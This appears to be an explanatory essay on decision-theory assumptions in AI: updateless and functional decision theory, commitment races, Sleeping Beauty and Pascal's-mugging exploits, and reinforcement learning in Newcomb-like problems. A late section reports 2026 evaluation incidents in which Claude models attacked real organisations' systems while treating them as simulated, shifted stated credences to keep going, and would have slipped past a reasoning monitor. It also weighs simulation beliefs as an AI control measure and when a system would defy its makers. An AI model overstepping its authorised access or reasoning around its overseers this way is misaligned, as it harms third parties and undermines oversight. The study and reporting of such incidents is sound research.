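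Wei Dai noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw an empty box, the real person can tell from the bomb that she is real and that the predictor made a mistake. The real person can then take Right without changing what the simulation did, and an updateless agent would do so. The disagreement arises only if the simulated person also saw a bomb. Dai grants that in that case someone who cares only about herself could reasonably take Right. He also grants that updateless theory cannot represent such a preference, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world and not to being a particular person in one. He thinks this limitation matters for humans but not much for AI systems, because nobody needs to make them selfish.

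### How accurate the predictor would have to be

Suppose the person values her life at $10 million. Before the prediction, a plan to take Left has an expected cost of $10 million times the predictor's error rate, while a plan to take Right has an expected cost of about $100.

| Predictor's error rate | Expected cost of planning to take Left | Better plan, judged in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion trillion | far less than a cent | Left |
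| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | Left |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | about equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | Right |

FDT therefore favours taking Left, the box with the bomb, only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions. An agent built to assume an error rate of one in a trillion trillion would take Left even if the true rate were one in a thousand, at an average cost of about $9,900 more than taking Right.

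It is hard to see how anyone could learn that the error rate was so low. By the rule of succession, even the break-even rate requires about 100,000 predictions without a mistake. A predictor that made a billion predictions a second would need more than 30 million years to build a record that supported an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. Only detailed knowledge of how the predictor works could justify that rate.

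A stranger can also falsely claim to be such a predictor. One commenter on MacAskill's essay thought it more likely that the person in Bomb had been misinformed. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the note's writer is a fraud who puts a bomb in Left for everybody. Planning to take Left then costs $10,000 on average, so even an updateless agent pays the $100.

If the agent starts with a much smaller credence in fraud, say one in a billion, planning to take Left costs it only about a cent. Once it sees the bomb, however, fraud is about a million billion times more likely than a genuine predictor's error, because a genuine predictor would have planted a bomb only if it had failed to foresee that the agent would take Left, which is extremely rare. The updateless agent can be practically certain that nobody predicted anything, but it still takes Left because it ranks its plans by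 its initial credences. If its designer should have put the chance of fraud at one in a thousand, nothing the agent sees at the boxes will correct the mistake.

### Schwarz's objections to FDT

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal, and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone with a ruinous secret, whose blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim will never face a similar situation again. According to FDT, the victim should refuse to pay, because blackmailers rarely bother people who refuse. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since the victim is already being blackmailed and can do nothing to change that. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises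 the other accepts.

Defenders of FDT usually argue that it gets better results, but that depends on which people are compared. People who would refuse to pay blackmailers may do better in general because blackmailers leave them alone, but among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do much better. One commenter argued that FDT does better overall because the situations in which it does worse are less likely. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thinks it fairer to compare theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems arose.

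He also describes a case in which he can see no advantage for FDT even on average. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose, for illustration, that a childless life is worth 10 to him, a miserable one 2 and never existing 0, and that there is a 90 per cent chance that his father followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would have had only a 10 per cent chance of existing, so that recommendation is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. If it recommended having them, he would certainly exist and be miserable, which is worth 2. He therefore has children and gets 2, when he could have had 10. He already existed because of his father's choice, which made his father miserable too.

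Schwarz would protect agents from blackmail by changing what they want. A causal reasoner with a strong sense of pride would rather be ruined than pay, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave it alone. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours. That assumption is less safe for software that other agents can copy and run to predict its choices.

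MacAskill raises the further difficulty of telling whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of its answer exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. The two machines compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". MacAskill argues that there is no further fact about which reading is right, and so no fact about what FDT recommends. One defender replies that the two processes only need to correspond in the respects that matter to the problem. An engineer would still have to specify those respects, which would build in a further assumption.

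MacAskill prefers to judge acts and agents separately. He thinks giving in to a blackmailer may be the right act, even if the best kind of agent to be is one that refuses. He expects the question of what to program into an AI system to have a messy answer that depends on the world it will operate in.

The dispute continues. In a comment on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which Bentham's Bulldog published in June 2026, a defender repeated that FDT wins in "fair" problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem as fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. Their claim therefore does not cover an agent that is wrong about the predictor.

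### An opponent nobody thought of

The person in Bomb knows exactly what kind of predictor she faces. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes an agent, Alice, whose plan fails because she has never thought of a certain kind of opponent.

Alice is playing Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each must either swerve or dare, meaning drive straight on. Her opponent moves first, but he is a predictor who already knows how she will respond to either move. Her payoffs are:

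| | Predictor swerves | Predictor dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | between −1 and 0 | −1 |
| Alice dares | 0 | −10 |

Once the predictor has dared, Alice does better to swerve, but if he foresees that she will swerve, he dares. If she plans to dare whatever he does, he foresees that too and swerves to avoid a crash, so she gets 0 instead of −1.

A player of Chicken can win by committing first, for example by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Both players therefore have a reason to commit before thinking for long, which creates a *commitment race*. Macé and colleagues worry that this pressure could lead an early, highly capable AI system to bind itself while still unaware of important possibilities.

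Alice has missed the possibility of a "crazy" predictor, who dares whatever her plan is. He need not be irrational, since he may, for example, have committed himself to a principle of fairness that has never occurred to her. If the probability of meeting such a predictor is p, a plan of always daring is worth −10p. A plan of swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor will then dare. Always daring is better only if p is below one tenth.

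If p is 0.05, always daring has an expected payoff of −0.5, so Alice is right to commit herself and a crash would be bad luck. If p is 0.5, the expected payoff is −5 and she should be ready to swerve. But Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she expects a payoff of 0. Then the predictor dares, which her model had ruled out. If she keeps to her plan, they collide and she gets −10.

### Revising the plan

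Macé and colleagues call an updateless agent *closed-minded* if it keeps to its plan even after it becomes aware of something new. Such a plan can become impossible to carry out, for instance if the agent discovers a rule that forbids the next step.

When an *open-minded* updateless agent thinks of a new possibility, it replaces its *prior*, the credences it started with, with the ones it now thinks it should have started with. It then follows the plan that is best by the new prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. If Alice thinks she should have considered normal and crazy predictors equally likely, she now values daring at −5 and swerving at −1, so she swerves.

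An open-minded Alice asks how likely she should have thought crazy predictors were before the game began, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would update on seeing this predictor dare. A normal predictor would have swerved if Alice had planned to dare, so that update could make her almost certain that this one was crazy. If she decides that her probability before the game should have been 5 per cent, she still dares, although a collision is now certain. Open-mindedness prevents crashes that she risked because she overlooked a possibility, but not those she would have risked knowingly. It would not save the person in Bomb, who learns of no new possibility.

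The repair also needs a rule for choosing the new prior, because an even split makes Alice swerve, while any figure below one tenth makes her dare. One proposal, "reverse Bayesianism", keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses but does not specify how much probability the new one should get. Macé and colleagues leave this rule as an input to their model, so a false assumption could enter there too.

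Open-mindedness also lets normal predictors exploit Alice. A normal predictor who knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors can dare so that she thinks of them. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues consider a variant in which the agent keeps its old plan whenever revising it would make it exploitable. With this rule, Alice beats the normal predictor but crashes into the crazy one. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version, which averages −1 if the two predictors are equally likely, compared with −5 for the variant.

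One commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in Chicken, and that Alice should simply act on her best current probabilities. The reply was that she could set aside some probability for possibilities she has not thought of, which might make her more cautious, but she would still need to know what to do when she thought of a specific one.

The person who first wrote about commitment races had a more serious objection. If agents revise their priors when someone surprises them, others will race to commit to outlandish threats, expecting these agents to revise and give in. The proposal's defenders answered that an agent that had known of such threats from the start would also have given in, so open-mindedness makes it no worse off. This answer is correct if the new prior reflects how common crazy opponents are. But if meeting one threatening opponent is enough to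 make the agent assign a high prior to crazy ones, others gain by threatening it.

### Whether an updateless agent can trust its prior

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that an agent faces a trade-off however it handles new information. If it lets its actions depend on what it learns, it can respond well to more situations, but others can exploit that dependence. If it doesn't, it is harder to exploit but may be unable to avoid conflict. The better choice depends on the agent's beliefs about its opponents, and Soto sees no rule that identifies it for every set of beliefs. Two updateless agents with different priors can each adopt the plan that looks best to them and end up in conflict.

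Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents never need to avoid information, because they respond to whatever they learn in the way their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed but said the problem remained, since the past self must decide which information to act on before it has learned much. He also doubted that greater intelligence would make coordination easy. As a system improves at Go, it beats humans more easily but not copies of itself, because the copies improve too.

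One commenter proposed that agents should update on their own calculations but not on what they observe, so that they never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto answered that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation, and that an agent could not count on others to follow the same rule. Another commenter defended open-mindedness as a standard. They argued that the standard itself can justify an agent in no longer being open-minded if it knows of a specific way that staying so would harm it, and that it otherwise has no good reason to stop.

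*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) gives a reason for an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) to revise its prior even when it has no opponents. Suppose that Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 on the basis of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. The calculation is the same each time, so an updateless agent that can afford it pays forever. After two years it has spent $10,400 for the sake of a world it has always known does not exist. If Omega used a digit of π instead of a coin, the agent would be paying for the sake of a mathematical impossibility.

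People who say that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging usually assume that its prior matches the story, with one fair coin and one honest predictor, Omega. A real agent has to learn which problem it faces, so its prior has to include many other possibilities. Demski imagines an agent that starts out 50 per cent confident that it will find itself in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose plan is to refuse to pay Omega on Earth. If the reward is more than $4,950, the agent refuses. It will still refuse after a lifetime on Earth without seeing a lizard, because it keeps ranking its plans by the original 50 per cent. Its prior is therefore a built-in assumption, which it keeps using to choose plans even after it learns that it lives on Earth.

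Demski's remedy, which he offers as an illustration rather than a settled principle, is for the agent to eventually update on everything it observes. Its prior would be the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that time would keep moving forward. If the delay were a year, the agent would pay Omega for a year and then stop, but it would still pay when Omega tossed a new coin. After a year on Earth, it would no longer care much about lizards.

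This goes further than the original proposal. A commenter who had worked on that proposal pointed out under Demski's post that it changes the prior only when the agent becomes aware of new possibilities or reconsiders how to choose a prior. The weekly request for $100 involves no possibility that the agent had overlooked, so a merely open-minded agent could keep paying.

A defender of the strict view can object that an agent that updates will act against its earlier plans, and so would want to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replies that this assumes the prior is reliable. Suppose engineers have a perfect description of what humans value but cannot decide which of two priors better represents human beliefs, and relying on the wrong one, even in part, would lead to a catastrophe. An AI system that was updateless about this question would keep giving weight to both priors even after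 it learned which was right. The engineers would clearly want it to use what it had learned.

Demski also replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that an updateless agent would choose to stay as it was. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results about when several versions of updateless agents would keep their properties over time. An agent could meet these conditions and still have a false prior, because it would use that prior to decide whether to change.

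## Assumptions about where the agent is and how much is at stake

An agent can accept bets that guarantee it a loss even when nobody is predicting its choices. Someone can design such bets if they know that the agent has a fixed way of reasoning about where it is in time, or that it puts no limit on how valuable an outcome can be. The agent may also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real, a question that became urgent in 2026 when AI systems attacked real organisations during tests.

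### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

"Halfers" say one half, arguing that the coin is fair and that Beauty learns nothing new by waking, since she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" say one third, because if the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, about 500 wakings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails.

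*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* traces the two answers to different rules for how an agent should reason when it does not know which observer it is. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, Beauty reasons as if her present waking were picked at random from those that actually occur, so heads keeps its probability of one half and the two wakings after tails get a quarter each. Under the *self-indication assumption*, she reasons as if it were picked at random from all the wakings that could have occurred, so each of the three gets a third.

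Repeating the experiment would not settle the dispute, because halfers and thirders agree that someone who always guesses tails is right in half the experiments and at two thirds of the wakings. They disagree about which of these figures Beauty's credence in tails should match.

The halfer's answer becomes expensive when combined with CDT. Suppose someone offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes:

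| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −$13 | +$16 |
| Bet at each waking | +$11 | −$9 |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −$2 | −$2 |

Sunday's bet is worth 0.5 × $16 − 0.5 × $13 = $1.50 on average, so she accepts. When she wakes, a halfer still gives heads a probability of one half. Accepting the bet now does not cause her to accept it on another day, so under CDT she considers it alone, values it at 0.5 × $11 − 0.5 × $9 = $1, and accepts again. If the coin landed heads, she wins the waking bet once and ends with −$13 + $11 = −$2. If it landed tails, she loses it twice and ends with $16 − $9 − $9 = −$2.

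A thirder who follows CDT also accepts Sunday's bet but refuses the waking bet, because she values it at 1/3 × $11 − 2/3 × $9, or about −$2.33.

A halfer can reply that CDT is at fault. The coin determines how many bets Beauty makes as well as whether she wins them, so the odds at which she should bet need not match her credence. If a bookmaker doubled the stake on a coin toss whenever the customer was going to lose, a customer who found out would refuse to bet, but would not conclude that the coin was biased. Beauty knows that she will reason the same way at every waking, so she can treat accepting as a policy that wins $11 on heads and loses $18 on tails. With a credence of one half, she values this policy at −$3.50 and refuses.

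EDT gives a halfer this result, because accepting now is evidence that she accepts on the other day too. But an evidential reasoner still faces a sure loss in a version with two coins, where the researchers wake Beauty on both days and wipe her memory in between. The first coin determines whether Monday's room is black or white. The second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, she accepts a bet that pays $22 if the second coin lands on "grey" and costs $20 if it lands on "opposite". Whenever she wakes in a black or white room, she can take another bet that costs $24 on "grey" and pays $9 on "opposite".

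She sees one such room if the coin lands "grey" and two if it lands "opposite", so when she is in one she gives "opposite" a probability of two thirds. Halfers and thirders agree about this, since she wakes twice however the coins land. A causal reasoner values the later bet at 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2 and refuses. An evidential reasoner expects to accept in both rooms if there are two, so she values accepting at 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4. Counting the earlier bet, she then loses $2 whether the coin lands "grey" ($22 − $24) or "opposite" (−$20 + $18).

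She counted the extra room twice, once in her credence of two thirds and again in the payoffs. The causal halfer in the original experiment made the opposite mistake and did not count the extra waking at all. To tell whether an assumption about self-location is safe, a designer therefore has to know which decision rule the system will use with it.

People rarely face experiments like this, but an operator can stop a program, erase its memory and restart it, or run several copies. To exploit the assumption, an attacker would have to convince the system that more than one instance of it may exist. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* notes that doing so honestly would mean repeatedly starting and stopping the system, and that a lie might fail or lead the system to unpredictable conclusions.

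### Prizes without limit

In the St. Petersburg game, a player starts with $2 and tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Each head doubles the winnings. The player has a one-in-two chance of winning $2, a one-in-four chance of $4, a one-in-eight chance of $8 and so on. Each of these infinitely many outcomes adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. An agent whose utility is proportional to money would pay any finite price to play. If it paid $1,000, it would make a profit only if it won $1,024 or more, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening.

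No real casino could pay every prize. If the casino's funds run out at 2³⁰ dollars, a little over $1 billion, the game is worth only $31. The agent goes wrong by assuming that prizes can keep growing forever. If it keeps that assumption, it will hand back any prize it wins, and pay a fee, to play again, because the prize is finite and the next game seems infinitely valuable.

The agent can also ruin itself even when it is free to stop. Suppose its winnings start at $2 and it can keep tossing a fair coin. Each head triples its winnings, but a tail wipes them out, ends the game and costs it $1 for every toss it has made. Stopping at once gives it $2, whereas tossing once and then stopping is worth 0.5 × $6 − 0.5 × $1 = $2.50 on average. Once it has $6, another toss is worth 0.5 × $18 − 0.5 × $2 = $8. One more toss always has a higher expected value than stopping, so the agent never stops to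 collect its winnings and continues until it gets a tail. It is then certain to lose money, and the average loss is $2.

### Promises that cost nothing to make

In *Pascal's mugging*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2009, a stranger exploits an agent by promising it an enormous reward in return for a small sacrifice. Suppose the agent would give up 1,000 units of utility and assigns probability p to the stranger delivering a reward worth R. Accepting has an expected utility of pR − 1,000. If p is one in a trillion, the agent refuses a reward of a trillion units, which adds only 1 to the expected utility. It accepts once the stranger promises more than a thousand trillion, and the stranger can promise any amount without having to deliver it.

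Razdan points out in *Bounding the Long Tail* that this gives the stranger control over all the agent's choices. A large enough promise will make the agent choose whichever of two options it would otherwise reject.

The calculation assumes that p stays the same as the promise grows, but a sensible agent might find bigger promises harder to believe. If doubling R at least halves p, then pR never rises, and a stranger who fails with a small promise will fail with a large one. However, the designer would have to ensure that the agent's credences fell this quickly for every kind of promise, including kinds nobody had thought of.

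A more direct remedy is *bounded utility*, which sets a limit on how valuable any outcome can be. If no outcome is worth more than a million units, a promise with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kept adds at most a millionth of a unit. Having utility grow more slowly than money, as it did for the penniless person offered $3 million, is not enough, because a game can be designed with prizes that grow fast enough to compensate. Protection against threats also requires a limit on how bad an outcome can be.

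An agent with bounded utility cares less about scale as its utility approaches the limit. Suppose a system values saving n lives at n/(n + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 without reaching it. Saving one billion people is worth 0.9990 and saving ten billion is worth 0.9999, so the system would rather save one billion for certain than have a 99.9 per cent chance of saving ten billion. Its designer can reduce this distortion by making utility level off at larger numbers of lives, but then a stranger can get more out of the system by promising to save a very large number.

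Razdan also objects that valuing each additional good thing as much as the last is not obviously irrational, and that limiting utility only to avoid paradoxes seems ad hoc. Razdan adds that a reward might raise the limit itself, for example by giving the agent a longer life or more computing power.

Razdan prefers to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. The economist Kenneth Arrow considered a fixed threshold and rejected it as arbitrary, partly because every possible outcome might fall below it, as could happen in a fair lottery with a trillion tickets. The philosopher N. J. Smith later let the threshold vary, provided that it never exceeds the probability of the most likely outcome. Razdan would set it no lower than the probability that the agent's own reasoning is broken, perhaps one in ten billion, arguing that a malfunction would better explain any evidence for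 a less likely claim.

That does not follow. The chance that a particular 12-digit number will win a draw is one in a trillion, yet someone who sees that number announced is right to believe it won. A malfunction could have produced any of the other numbers, so it is a poor explanation for this one. The threshold also fails to stop a stranger whom the agent considers slightly more credible. If the agent thinks he has a one-in-a-billion chance of being honest, and its utility has no limit, he can still get it to give him whatever he asks for. Razdan recommends limiting utility too, where the system's goal allows it, and this would provide most of the protection against such a stranger.

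### Believing that the world is a simulation

Suppose an AI system's developers toss a coin. On heads, they run 999 simulations of the system and then the real one, and on tails they run only the real one. A system given this information that reasons like a halfer puts its chance of being real at 50.05 per cent. A system that reasons like a thirder counts 1,001 possible instances of itself, two of them real, and puts the chance at about 0.2 per cent.

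The difference can determine which acts look harmless. Suppose an act earns the system 1 point on a task but does harm worth 100 points if the world is real. The halfer expects about 50 points of harm and refrains, while the thirder expects 0.2 and goes ahead. This result assumes that the system counts the benefit even in a simulation but counts the harm only if the world is real. If neither counted in a simulation, the system should choose as if the world were real, because its choice would matter only in that case.

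Believing that it is in a simulation can also make a system more careful. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* suggests encouraging this belief as a way to control AI, since a system has a reason to behave well if it expects the people running its simulation to switch it off for bad behaviour. Suppose a system is 99 per cent confident that it is in a simulation. It gets 1 unit of utility if it cooperates, whereas if it defies its makers it gets nothing in a simulation and M units in reality. The expected utility of defiance is then 0.01 × M. The system cooperates if its goal can never be worth more than 10 units, but not if it could get 1,000 by taking over the real world. This kind of control therefore works best on systems with bounded utility. Even then it might not last, because the system could become less confident that it was in a simulation if nobody ever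 intervened.

A system that expects observers to punish harm becomes more careful, whereas one that thinks its observers want it to attack and that its victims are not real becomes less careful. The second case includes an AI system in a cybersecurity exercise that believes everything it can reach is part of the exercise.

### The evaluation incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident examined in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Each Claude model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of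 information from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access open.

The premise that the models were cut off from the internet was a false factual claim, which an engineer could have checked by inspecting the network. A philosophical bug concerns a disputed philosophical question, so these incidents are not examples of one. They do, however, show AI systems keeping a premise despite evidence against it.

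In July, Anthropic said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Claude Mythos 5 had written early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and never reconsidered. Its attack affected 15 outside systems.

In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its July account of what the models believed, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It now described Mythos 5's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1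 per cent of its actions.

The researchers also reran the model from points in the original record with altered evidence. In runs starting just before it committed to the attack, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of runs, the same as before. When a line in the record stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

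These results make it doubtful that a sincere false belief caused the attack. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent without any new evidence. An agent using its credence to decide whether to proceed would have had no reason to change it then. But the outright statement did stop the original attack, so what the model took to be real still had some influence on what it did. Tools for examining the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that it doubted its own statements.

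The belief seems to have mattered more for an unreleased research model. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It always stopped if the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never if the statement was that the internet was simulated.

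Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the two shared a name and the exercise network could reach it. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that, when asked about its target, that model never identified it as an unrelated third party; it described the target as a machine built for the exercise 79 per cent of the time and as a real machine that was part of the exercise the other 21 per cent.

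A false premise can also mislead a monitor checking the system. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. This monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

Mythos 5 was involved in another incident between 25 and 28 July, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The model tried to attack a real open-source software project and failed. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

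AISI and Anthropic published further findings on 23 October. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, reports that the model often continued after researchers told it that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), adding a warning about harm to real people to the model's notes before the attack reduced the share of reruns in which it attacked from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, explicit evidence that the developers were real raised the share in which it stopped only from 2 to 5 per cent. In its reasoning, the model described the people who ran the project as part of the simulation, but other users in the same conversation as real.

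## How training builds an assumption into a system

In Anthropic's tests, the prompts included the premise that the models' surroundings were simulated. A system can also acquire a premise in training that nobody stated. The way it learns from rewards can make it act as though it followed a decision theory, even if no programmer chose one.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The usual mathematical model is a *Markov decision process*, in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the system's action. The system's policy, meaning the probability it gives each action in each state, affects the world only through the actions it produces.

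*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this assumption fails. Suppose engineers test a self-driving car by having it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. The car has fewer accidents on its careful days and takes only a little longer to arrive, so the engineers make it drive carefully all the time. Once the car is on sale and people know that it never takes risks, they cut in front of it. Its journeys become much longer, and careful driving prevents fewer accidents than it did in the test. The engineers couldn't have measured this effect in their test, because other drivers didn't know when the car was driving carefully.

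### Learning to take both boxes

Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomb-like decision process* as a Markov decision process in which the rewards and the next state can also depend directly on the policy. The reward for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′ under policy π is R(s, a, s′, π).

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take only the opaque box, and fills that box with probability p. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average, and two-boxing earns 10p + 5.

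| Probability of one-boxing | Average reward when it takes one box | Average reward when it takes both | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more in every row, but the best policy is to take one box every time.

A *value-based* learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each action in each state. After each attempt, it moves the estimate for that action a little towards the reward it received, and it mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it starts by taking one box half the time. Two-boxing gives a higher reward, so the learner two-boxes more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and both estimates fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays higher. The learner's average reward drops from 7.5 to 5.

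Bell and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind can settle only on a ratifiable policy. For them, a policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually picks the action with the highest estimated reward almost every time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles.

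The result holds because a learner that still occasionally tries two-boxing cannot settle on one-boxing. If it did, the predictor would fill the opaque box almost every time, so one-boxing would earn 10. But its occasional tries at two-boxing would earn 15, and once its estimates reflected the difference, it would switch. A learner that never tried two-boxing could keep taking one box and earning 10, but only because it had not learned that two-boxing earns more.

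More data will not help the learner, because its estimates are already accurate. It has an estimate for each action but none for each policy, so it cannot record that one-boxers earn more. Like a causal decision theorist, it compares the two actions while holding fixed the chance that the box is full. Holding that chance fixed is a built-in assumption, although no programmer had to state it as a claim about rationality.

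The same algorithm takes one box if the predictor forecasts the act itself. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process if the predictor's accuracy is fixed. The learner's estimates then approach the expected payoffs that EDT assigns to the two acts. Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen had earlier found, in an experiment reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), that unmodified learners facing Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma chose the actions with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues think that forecasting the policy is more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise its actions but anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

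One ratifiable policy can also be worse than another. Suppose two copies of a learner each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because a copy that switched to A alone would get nothing. The learners could therefore settle on B and earn 1 each instead of 2.

### When no single choice is stable

Bell and colleagues also turn Death in Damascus into a learning problem. The traveller earns 10 for surviving and nothing for dying, and Death chooses each city with the same probability as the traveller's policy does. Always going to the same city is not ratifiable, because the other city would then be safe. If the traveller chooses each city half the time, both are worth 5, so this policy is ratifiable, and it is also the best one available.

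Some learners cannot follow that policy. An *epsilon-greedy* learner picks the action with the highest estimate, except for a small probability, epsilon, of trying another. With epsilon at 1 per cent, it always gives one city a probability of 99 per cent. Death usually goes there too, so the learner survives only about 2 per cent of the time. The estimate for that city falls until the other city's is higher, then the learner switches and so does Death. The learner may end up visiting the cities equally often, but this does not protect it, because Death responds to its current probabilities, not its long-run average.

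A *softmax* learner can do better, because it gives similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the action with the highest estimate, and this setting falls as the learner gains experience. Bell and colleagues tested this learner on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, for an average reward of about 6.7. They ran at least 20,000 trials for each cooling rate and checked the learner after 5,000 rounds. It reliably found the right mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough.

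Slow cooling does not always work. Bell and colleagues constructed a game with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each equally often, and proved that a softmax learner almost surely never settles on it. Whenever the learner gets close to that policy, further learning moves it away. They also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses moves with the same probabilities as the learner, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth -10. In five runs, an epsilon-greedy learner kept changing the move it played most often, at longer and longer intervals. They suspect it never settles, but could not prove it.

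These results cover simple value-based learners that do not build a model of their environment. Bell and colleagues leave other methods to future work, including *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly. They suggest that a learner could in principle avoid the problem by estimating the reward of each whole policy, but they do not know how practical this would be.

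Collecting new data after each change of policy is not enough. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) shows that when a learner's policy changes its environment, repeated retraining can lead to a *performatively stable* policy, which is the best policy for the environment it creates. In Newcomb's problem, a developer who starts with a one-boxing system will observe that the opaque box is full and retrain the system to take both boxes. The opaque box will then be empty, and further retraining will leave the system taking both.

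*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) distinguishes a stable policy from a *performatively optimal* one, which gets the most reward when its effect on the environment is taken into account. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods all aimed for stable policies even though these were suboptimal.

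### Learning from what would have happened

In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper argues more broadly that systems that learn only from what happened will tend towards EDT, while those that also learn from what would have happened if they had acted differently will tend towards CDT.

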